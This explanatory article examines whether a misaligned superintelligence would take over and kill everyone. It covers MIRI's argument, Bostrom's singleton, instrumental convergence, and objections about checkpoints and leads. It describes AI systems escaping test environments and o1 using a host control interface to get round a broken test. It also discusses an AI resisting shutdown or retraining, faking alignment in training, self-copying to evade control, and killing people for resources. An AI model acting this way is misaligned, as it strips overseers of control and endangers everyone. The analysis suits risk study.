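# Would a misaligned superintelligence kill everyone? The dispute over takeover by a single AI and human survivors

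## What loss of control, takeover, extinction and a singleton mean

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done. No such system exists yet, though several companies are trying to build one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership. According to a well-known argument, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would take control of the world, and every human would then die. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put this conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

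That conclusion combines events that could happen separately. An AI could escape human control without ruling anything, or rule everything and leave people alive. Some of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is comes from people using the same words for different events.

### From misalignment to extinction

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, counts an AI as misaligned only if it goes "egregiously" against its developer's intentions and no other human group controls it. The second condition excludes a stolen system controlled by a foreign army. Such a system might do terrible things, but some humans would still be in charge of it.

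Loss of control, in the full sense, is a situation in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. AI systems can behave in misaligned ways without this happening. In the summer of 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). The developers had not wanted this, but the lapses were local and brief, and both companies could still pause some of their evaluations and add monitoring.

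A loss of control could stop well short of a takeover. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, notes that an AI which defects on its creators may only be trying to reach a position where it can act more autonomously and fend off stronger AIs. For example, humans would have lost control of a system that handled much of the world's banking and had copied itself so widely that nobody could switch it off, but if it sought only to keep running, governments would continue to govern.

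Takeover means that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. Redwood Research's definition excludes cases where the AIs acquire that power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. Under this definition, a takeover isn't necessary for disempowerment, which is the permanent loss of humans' ability to decide their own future, whether or not they stay alive. Suppose AIs come to do nearly all the world's work over a decade. People retire on the proceeds, and officials keep their titles while AIs make every important decision. If the AIs gained this power through deals with humans and kept their side, humans would have lost control of their future without a takeover.

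Takeover doesn't strictly entail permanent disempowerment either. A takeover disempowers people while it lasts, and Redwood Research treats disempowerment as its usual result. But an AI might seize power and then break down ten years later because of a fault that all its copies share, leaving humans to govern again. This is far-fetched for a superintelligence, but less so for an AI that is only somewhat more capable than people.

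Disempowerment does not entail extinction either. Redwood Research describes an AI that keeps humans alive in a shelter while its industrial expansion, the rapid growth of AI-run factories, mining and energy capture, boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere. The people in the shelter might be fed and healthy, but they would have no influence on anything outside it.

Extinction is the death of every human, as distinct from the death of most. A catastrophe that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million alive. Redwood Research's definition of extinction covers deaths that a takeover causes within 300 years. It counts as dead anyone whom the AI has altered, without informed consent, into an extremely different person, but not someone who agrees to continue as an upload, a digital emulation of their brain. Under this definition, an AI that rewired every brain on Earth to approve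 of its rule would have caused extinction even if everyone's body stayed alive, though another writer could accept the same facts and report no deaths.

Extinction is also possible without a takeover. An AI might kill everyone with a pathogen and then stop working because nobody was left to run the power stations, leaving neither humans nor machines in control.

### Bostrom's singleton

The argument that everyone dies usually involves one AI in charge. The standard term for a world with one party in charge is "singleton", which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The word comes from set theory,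 where it means a set with one member.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine, since the definition doesn't mention machines or harm. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler. For example, a moral code might direct its followers to give preferential treatment to others who follow it. Once enough people have adopted the code and can monitor compliance, the rest have a selfish reason to join, and the code may spread until it coordinates the whole world. Cultures that independently arrived at the same fundamental values would also qualify, since Bostrom uses "agency" in a very broad sense.

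A singleton also doesn't have to be oppressive or uniform. It could contain many different people and institutions pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might enforce only a few conditions, such as basic security, and people might barely notice it in daily life. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that no country can safely leave on its own.

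Bostrom writes that a singleton could be "good, bad, or neutral". When a single state goes wrong today, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, and some of its people can emigrate, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours to make any of this possible. *Singleton*, an entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, adds that a singleton may obliterate civilisation upon coming to power. The word is therefore a poor guide to who survives. Bostrom judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but he was including world republics as well as conquering machines, so his judgement is not a forecast of rule by one AI.

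A thousand AIs that dependably acted on one plan would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton. If two misaligned AIs instead divided the Earth between them and neither could overrule the other, there would have been a takeover but no singleton. That arrangement is usually called a multipolar world, in which several AIs, states or firms hold serious power and none can overrule the rest.

### Having a decisive advantage and using it

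Bostrom calls the lead that one party would need to dominate all others a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". She separates the question of whether a project will attain such an advantage from whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton.

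High capability does not guarantee the advantage. Katja Grace notes that the copies of an AI program might together outperform all of humanity without dominating anyone, because different owners control different copies. The AI would then not be one strategic unit, and Grace observes that technologies usually turn out this way.

The power to destroy is also different from the power to rule. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that such an advantage depends on circumstances, so a technology that could have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that domination may require safety from every present and future attack, which is much harder to achieve than a credible threat of ruin. Sotala coined the term "major strategic advantage" for the lower bar of being able to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI that cleared only this bar might move too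 early, kill hundreds of millions of people and fail to take over.

Readers of Grace's summary applied the concept to the United States just after the Second World War, when it alone had atomic bombs. One proposed that it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the enemy was off balance. Another doubted this, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. The United States never made the attempt, and the disagreement shows how hard it is to tell, even afterwards, whether a lead was decisive.

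A third reader suggested that the American government would have refused a gamble with even odds of hegemony and destruction, but that an AI without the usual aversion to risk might accept it. Bostrom claims more generally that the factors that dissuade a human organisation from using a decisive advantage to form a singleton would not work equally well on an AI. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) reports this claim and finds it plausible. The advantage could also be used only in part. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a power that forcibly stops every other AI programme and in exchange promises not to interfere in other countries' affairs, which would be close to a singleton with very few rules.

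### Three questions and the dispute of September 2026

The argument that everyone dies involves three separate questions: whether a misaligned AI takes over, whether it rules alone, and who survives. Someone could consistently expect many AIs to take over and leave most people alive, or a single AI to take over and kill everyone. Some of the specialist literature similarly breaks the argument into parts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, assigns a probability to each premise of its argument for catastrophe. The public debate, which a great many people joined in September 2026, is rarely this careful.

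On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Huamani reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in both Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In a follow-up quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger said that the risk from present models was low and that the worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement,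 in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Hubinger's figure is for extinction, and it conceals at least two judgements. If one assumes for simplicity that AI could kill everyone only by way of a takeover, then

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover).

Two people can both estimate a 10% chance of human extinction from an AI takeover and still disagree greatly about how likely humans are to lose control of the world. Someone who thinks a takeover would have a 90% chance of killing everyone must put the chance of a takeover at about 11%, while someone who thinks it would have a 25% chance must put it at 40%.

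Other statements from that autumn group extinction with other bad outcomes. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, spoke of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", according to Axios. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The survey is good evidence for Alexander's point that concern extends well beyond the companies' own staff. But it doesn't show how many of those researchers expect people to die, because a respondent who expected humans to live comfortably on a reserve could give the same answer as one who expected no survivors. Soares wrote that month in the news outlet Zeteo that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques,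 the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. His statement is clear about the outcome but conditional on someone building such AI. Hubinger's estimate is unconditional, so the two cannot be compared directly.

The sceptics also addressed different questions. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* accepted that the fears were sincere but rejected the percentages as guesswork. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objected more to the framing than to the numbers, arguing that the AI industry had set the terms of the debate. That may be a fair complaint about whom the press treats as an expert, but it doesn't affect how likely a takeover is.

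Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, argued in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that the familiar takeover scenarios confuse intelligence with power. A machine trying to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission, and would meet lawsuits and protesters. Courts would do little to stop a system that had already seized power, but they are a reasonable objection to the assumption that intelligence alone would let it do so. Walsh also doubted that the usual weapons would kill everyone. He guessed that existing nuclear stockpiles could kill perhaps half of humanity, mostly through famine, which would be an unprecedented disaster but not extinction.

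The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised the objection that bears most closely on survival. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that he did not believe machines were trying to take over. But he argued that even a reader who granted them the motive and the superintelligence would still have to explain how the two lead to human extinction. Coxon had conceded part of this, writing that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" (quoted in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*). Marcus is right that this step needs its own argument. The usual argument assumes only that the AI gives human survival no weight while it puts the Earth to other uses, not that it hates anyone.

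## Why an indifferent superintelligence would be expected to kill everyone

The best-known defenders of the argument that an indifferent AI would kill everyone work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Problem*, a long statement of MIRI's position, compares humanity to crabgrass that the builders on a construction site don't think about.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case at greater length in their book. As a list of premises, the argument looks like this:

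1. A superintelligence will have goals that reach far into the world, and it will pursue them persistently.
2. Those goals will not be the ones its developers intended.
3. More resources and fewer threats help with almost any such goal.
4. The superintelligence will be able to take the resources and remove the threats.
5. It will give human survival no weight.
6. So it will put the Earth to uses that humans cannot survive, and everyone will die.

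*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, agrees with about half of the book but says it proves a fair bit less than it claims. Some of the book's premises do have much more support than others.

### Goals that reach far into the world

In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an AI with a goal reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, but need not feel anything. The chess program Stockfish steers games in this way. If an opponent blocks its plan, it finds another, and it plays at full strength against every opponent.

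According to MIRI, long and difficult tasks require this kind of behaviour. Large engineering projects keep running into obstacles, so an AI that can finish one must be skilled and persistent at finding ways round them. An AI without that persistence would fail at the work companies most want it to do.

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI asked its o1 model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. A fault in the test setup stopped the software from starting. The model scanned the network and found that it could reach a control interface on the host machine. It then started a new copy of the software with a command to print the string, and read the result in the logs. Yudkowsky attributes this behavior to training, which he says reinforced chains of reasoning that ended in correct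 answers and so taught the model to notice errors, back up and try other approaches. The episode is good evidence of persistence at a task the testers had set, but it doesn't show that the model had a goal beyond that task.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that an AI could be useful without being the dangerous kind of agent. The dangerous kind is a utility maximiser, which always takes whatever action scores best on some fixed measure of outcomes, and so has a reason to control anything that might affect its score. Perfect maximisation is computationally intractable, so real systems fall somewhere on a range. Grace puts a thermostat at one end and, near the other, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. A useful AI might be much less of a maximiser than that. For example, an AI that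 worked to make Walmart profitable could plan and forecast like a good executive without inventing nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because it wouldn't be searching every possible action for the most profitable one.

Grace thinks the market might even favour such systems. If maximisers tend to do great damage whenever their goals are slightly off, their owners will suffer some of it. Employers also already tend to prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

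Part of this argument is dated. In August 2022, Grace imagined, as one possibility, an economy in which most demand was for systems like image generators, which turn an input into an output and stop. MIRI's researchers point out that the leading companies are explicitly trying to make their models goal-oriented. Still, an AI could work persistently at a long task without treating the rest of the world as material for it.

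Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such restraint would survive in a superintelligence. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they imagine a very lazy person who could create a tireless servant. Making the servant saves effort, so the lazy person may well do it, and a restrained AI could build an unrestrained successor for the same reason. They accept that developers could, at significant expense, penalise an AI in training for trying too hard, but they predict that this would be only a superficial fix and would fail as the AI grew more capable and modified itself.

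Grace is less sure that self-modification leads to any particular result. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict in how it ranks oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular. Grace concedes that such failed repairs may be rarer than successful ones, and nobody has shown how often either would happen. The opposing case rests on a judgement that maximising is the simpler structure for a planning system. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their analogies as simplifications of an argument that is harder to convey.

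Their other reply is that competition would push companies to build driven AIs. A company with an easygoing AI would expect more profit from a driven one, and if it held back, a rival would build one. Even if nearly all superintelligences were harmless, a single driven one would be enough for the argument, provided the others didn't stop it.

Grace also points out that an agent has reason to conquer the universe only if it cares about distant outcomes. People often plan years ahead but rarely a century, so customers may have little reason to train AIs with very long horizons. This is a fair point about conquering the universe, but it is weaker for the Earth, because an AI that could seize the world's power stations in a month would have a reason to do so even for a goal set for the following year.

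### Goals that nobody intended

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence is compatible in principle with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence could, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to predict, plan and find effective means, and his main reason for the thesis is that a search for effective plans works equally well whatever the plans are for. He offers the thesis as a reply to the many people who expect a superintelligence to be wise as well as clever, and to see for itself that killing everyone would be wrong.

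Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily act morally. One might object that enough intelligence would bring moral knowledge, which would change what the AI wants. If the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, this objection fails, but Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume being right. An AI's existing desires might be strong enough to override any pull from its moral beliefs, or it might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except for any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning is the ability that makes an AI dangerous.

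As Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains, the thesis asserts only that the possible AI designs include some that make paperclips and some that are nice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people worried about AI of moving from this claim to a much stronger one, that intelligence and motivation will be almost unrelated in practice and that good goals are therefore extremely unlikely. The criticism is justified wherever someone cites orthogonality as the whole reason to expect bad goals. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* objects that developers can't write an overriding desire into an AI, because they train it and accept whatever values emerge. But if that makes it hard to give an AI a mad goal on purpose, giving it a good one would be just as hard.

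The argument therefore needs a separate claim about training, which MIRI supports with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors reproduce, including a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a reliable guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* gives the starker example of birth control, which people use to prevent reproduction even though evolution shaped their desires to promote it. MIRI's researchers expect training to similarly give an AI goals that match the developers' intentions in familiar conditions but depart from them once the AI has new options.

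Grace thinks the mismatch between an AI's values and ours could be small. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one, such as our dislike of boredom, might lead to a future that repeats the same perfect moment forever. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose. If AIs learn values as well as they learn faces, their errors may be no larger than the differences between two people's values.

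This is a good reply to anyone who imagines programmers writing a list of values and forgetting one. It is weaker if the AI understands that it is in training and imitates the intended goal, and Grace concedes that such an AI could have almost any values. Developers can also see whether a generated face has a nose, but nobody has an equally dependable way to look inside a model and check its goals.

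### More resources and fewer threats

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If so, we may be able to predict some of an AI's behaviour even if its goals are strange. Bostrom credits Stephen Omohundro, who had earlier called these tendencies "basic drives", but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, but people with very different ambitions do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with those ambitions.

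An AI with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the AI still exists, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has reason to protect its goal from change. A sand-counting AI would judge being retrained to grow wheat as a disaster by its current goal, because much less sand would get counted. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an AI that adopts a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

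Conflict over resources matters most for human survival. Grace imagines two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to take it from the other. In *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the point to an AI that cares only about software. They compare it to humans, who evolved above ground and have few desires about what lies a hundred metres down, but dig enormous pit mines because so many of the things they want contain metal.

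An AI with goals that seem easy to satisfy might stop early. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that an AI with many goals would keep going if even one of them could never be fully satisfied. Even an AI whose only goal was to paint a particular car red could spend more energy making sure the car was red, and then defending it forever against anyone with blue paint. This example assumes that the AI keeps acting for smaller and smaller gains in certainty, which Grace's less single-minded systems would not do.

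Instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to take things, but other reasons can outweigh it. The money in the till would help a shop assistant with almost any ambition, but most shop assistants leave it alone because they might get caught and because they think stealing is wrong. The argument holds only if neither the risk of getting caught nor a belief that taking things is wrong would restrain the AI.

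### Whether humans could intervene

At minimum, MIRI pictures a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than humans, getting through about two hundred years of thought each week. MIRI expects them to beat us for the same reason a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century. Its researchers admit that thinking faster doesn't speed up everything, but they expect a fast thinker to economise on slow experiments, much as the engineers of a space probe plan carefully because they can't keep launching new ones.

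Grace thinks people overestimate what individual intelligence can achieve. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists alive, working on it. On this view, an AI somewhat smarter than one person should not be expected to outdo a whole society. MIRI describes something much more capable, comparable to a nation of scientists, so the objection counts more against an early takeover by a modestly superhuman system than against MIRI's scenario.

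A popular objection holds that humanity would have several chances to stop such a system before it could do any harm. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. A dangerous superintelligence would have to pass a series of points at which humans make a choice:

- whether to build it at all;
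- whether to give up control of the energy and chips it runs on;
- whether to automate the whole economy;
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- whether to shut it down once it becomes threatening.

People could intervene at any of these points, so on this argument they can prevent the catastrophe. Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off.

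Swoboda and colleagues see little hope of stopping a superintelligence once it exists. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and break into military networks even if nobody gave it access. It would also expect people to try to switch it off, and could prepare by copying itself to many places or making power grids and banks depend on it. They think deciding not to build it is more promising, but developers would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, when new abilities often surprise them, and everyone would then have to hold back. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

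Their reply partly assumes what is in dispute, because it defines a superintelligence as excelling at planning and persuasion. The late checkpoints do look useless against such a system, but they might work against a weaker AI that moved too soon. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one critic objected that MIRI's text relies on a very fast transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and estimated that a three-year gap between the two would make a takeover about three times less likely. A further question is whether other AIs would oppose an AI that got past humans.

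### Soares's routes to death

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares describes several ways a superintelligence that had taken power and placed no value on people would kill them. He regards the outcome as overdetermined, since one of these would be enough.

The first reason is that living things contain energy. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. An indifferent AI has reason to harvest this energy if it gets more out than it uses in the harvest, even if it isn't short of energy. Soares adds that an early gain in speed could be worth a lot, since distant galaxies keep passing out of reach as the universe expands.

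People could also die because the AI ruins their habitat. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares in the comments, thought the by-products of rapid industrial expansion on Earth were a more important and more plausible cause of death. MIRI likewise expects that waste and heat from self-replicating machinery could make the planet uninhabitable within a few months.

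Waste heat from industry would eventually be enough to kill everyone. The Earth can shed heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to warm up to radiate more. If machines on its surface released as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, a simple calculation gives an average temperature of nearly 70°C, compared with about 15°C now. That would take several thousand times the energy humanity uses today. If industrial energy use started at today's level and doubled every month, it would reach that amount in a little over a year.

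In Soares's third route, the AI kills people to remove a threat. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and the second might be a serious rival to the first. The AI could watch everybody closely enough to prevent this, but Soares thinks killing them would be easier than building a surveillance system that clever people can't subvert. Another commenter countered that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with what the people themselves consume. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. The AI might also destroy the chip factories and leave the people alone.

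The rival motive is therefore strongest early, while the AI is still weak enough for human resistance to matter and has few resources to spare for guarding people. Christiano held a similar view, and thought a weak AI might also kill a great many people by making threats and carrying them out.

The last way humans might hope to survive is by being useful to the AI, as workers or trading partners. Soares replies that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy keeping them. We still keep cows, but partly because nobody can yet rearrange a cow's atoms into something more useful to us. An AI with that skill could turn a human into a better trading partner, or into a machine that did the same work without payment.

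### A little sunlight

Some people expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone and mine asteroids because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky wrote his sunlight example to refute that inference, and it begins with how much of the Sun's output the Earth receives.

Imagine a sphere centred on the Sun, with a radius r equal to the Earth's distance of about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. All the Sun's light passes through its surface, which has an area of 4πr². The Earth, whose radius R is about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, blocks a disc of area πR². The share of sunlight that reaches it is therefore

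πR² / 4πr² = R² / 4r² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that enclosed the Sun but left a hole for the Earth would give up that fraction of its income. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can obviously afford it, but he won't hand it over unless he has some reason to.

Yudkowsky insists that the comparison shows only that being rich doesn't explain why someone gives a gift. He isn't accusing Arnault of meanness, and he agrees that Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted. If a superintelligence did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because a human body runs on about 100 watts and eight billion people need only 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

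The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ assumes that the hole follows the Earth round its orbit. If the hole can't move, the AI has to leave open a band that covers the whole orbit. The band is 2R wide and 2πr long, so its share of the sphere is

(2R × 2πr) / 4πr² = R / r ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵.

This gives up nearly 100,000 times as much sunlight, and the equivalent request to Arnault rises from $77 to about $7 million. Both figures are minimums for a plain gap, since they treat the Sun as a point. A shell much closer to the Sun would need a wider gap, because light reaches the Earth from the Sun's whole disc.

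An indifferent AI would refuse either request, so the difference doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument, but it would matter if the AI cared a little about people. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its energy for people could allow the moving hole but not the fixed one. At a trillionth, it could allow neither, but it could still supply the 800 gigawatts, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. The energy needed to spare people therefore depends heavily on whether they keep the Earth as it is or merely stay alive.

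By the same arithmetic, the biosphere would supply little energy as fuel. On Soares's rough figure, it holds about as much energy as the sunlight that falls on the Earth in ten days. The Sun gives off that much energy in about 0.0004 seconds.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could go to space and still use up the Earth. Humans have plenty of land, yet both species of chimpanzee are endangered because we can keep our land and take theirs too. An AI would also start out on the Earth. Even if it wanted only a few solar systems, the most straightforward way to reach them would be to use up the nearest material, which would kill the people living here. This is a convincing answer to the claim that an AI would have no use for the Earth, but it doesn't explain why an AI with any reason at all to spare people would refuse to make such a small sacrifice.

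### The weight that rests on indifference

Soares himself says at the top of his post that it concerns only an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity. When commenters pressed him, he acknowledged, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that this point was not enough to make the whole argument, which also requires showing that an AI is unlikely to care about people at all. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, he and Yudkowsky describe this second point as one of two relatively central points in their replies to optimists. The other is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

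The premise that the AI is indifferent to people matters more than any other to whether they survive. The premises about goals, resources and power lead to a takeover. If one of them fails, humans may keep control, but if they all hold, they still don't show whether the AI would keep people alive. Orthogonality doesn't settle this, because it allows for an AI that cares only about sand and also for one that cares mostly about sand and very slightly about people. Showing that training will miss its target doesn't settle it either, because an AI could have badly wrong goals and still have a small preference for leaving people alive.

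The argument also requires the AI to be almost completely indifferent to human survival. An AI that devoted just 0.1% of its resources to human survival would have more than enough to keep everyone alive without blocking their sunlight. Christiano called this the crux. He argued that killing people gains the AI so little that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would outweigh the gain. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem.

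## Whether one AI would come to dominate all others

An AI that had got past every human attempt to stop it might still face other AIs of similar ability. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that one AI could nevertheless end up ruling alone. AI might improve so quickly after reaching roughly human level that the leading project gains a large lead over the rest, and with it a decisive strategic advantage. An AI with that advantage would use it to form a singleton, because it would have fewer reasons than a human organisation to hold back.

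Someone could find each of these steps likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each step had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all three holding would be only about 34%.

### From a head start to a singleton

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from human-level to superintelligent, and the shorter it is, the more a head start matters. Suppose two projects are three months apart. If takeoff lasts ten years, they go through it almost together. If it lasts one month, the leader has a superintelligence two months before its rival's takeoff begins.

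The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement. *God Hates Singletons*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, rejects the idea of a singleton, a single AI that dominates all others, but begins with the case for it. An AI could rewrite its own processes and add hardware in ways no person can, and each gain in ability would help it find the next. Believers in a singleton also assume that better technology centralises power, because strong agents can dominate weak ones and use what they take to grow stronger.

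Bostrom also gives reasons why a leading AI might keep its lead, and *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* restates them before criticising them. Human organisations tend to become less efficient as they grow, since staff pursue their own interests and messages pass through more layers of management. The parts of an AI, by contrast, could all share one goal, and they would have no motive to sell its secrets, as a disloyal employee might. Even a rival that watched the leader closely would need time to switch to the leader's method, which might require different equipment or a different architecture.

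A human organisation that could rule the world might decide not to. A government that already has most of what it wants gains little from conquering the rest of the world. It may follow a rule against starting wars instead of calculating whether each war would benefit it. It may not be sure that its lead is real, and its generals may refuse its orders.

There are reasons to doubt Bostrom's claim that the considerations that hold governments back from using a lead to take over would restrain an AI less. An AI with several goals has to weigh them against each other, and the plan that serves them best overall may not involve ruling anyone. The idea that an AI would act purely on calculation also fits a hand-written program better than today's models, which learn from human writing and could pick up some human hesitations from it. And an AI may be just as unsure as a government whether its lead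 is decisive. On the other hand, a leading AI that knows a rival with different goals is three months behind has a strong reason to act while it can, even if it is cautious by nature.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

A simple formula shows why people who agree about who is ahead can disagree about whether it matters. Suppose a leader's capability doubles every d months, so that after t months it has grown from C to C × 2^(t/d). A rival follows the same curve L months later, so its capability at that moment is C × 2^((t − L)/d). Dividing the first by the second gives

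ratio = 2^(L/d).

| Lead | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |

A six-month lead makes the leading AI twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a real example, comparing closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* explains that the comparison uses the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind and that closed models doubled their task length every 5.5 months. The formula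 gives a ratio of closed to open task length of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, which matches the ratio Mozilla reports.

The formula assumes that both sides improve at the same rate, but Mozilla's own figures show different rates. Open models were doubling their task length every 3.9 months, and would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued. The leader could also be the one improving faster. If it started out twice as capable as its rival and then sped up, doubling every three months while the rival still took six, it would be eight times as capable a year later.

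The meaning of the ratio is also unclear, because a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't twice as powerful in military terms. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, points out that the difficulty of many problems grows polynomially or exponentially with their size, and concludes that extra computing power generally brings only logarithmic gains. For example, if looking one move further ahead in a conflict doubles the computation, an AI with 64 times its rival's computing power can look only six moves further. That might be enough to win at chess, but it doesn't guarantee victory in a war where both sides have incomplete information.

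The formula also gives no threshold at which a ratio becomes decisive. A leader may have to beat everyone else combined. Suppose that capabilities simply add up and that ten rivals join forces. If each is half as capable as the leader, together they have five times its capability. If each has only a sixty-fourth of the leader's capability, the leader has more than six times as much as all ten. The number of rivals, and whether they cooperate, can therefore matter as much as the gap between first and second place.

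### Slow progress and quick imitation

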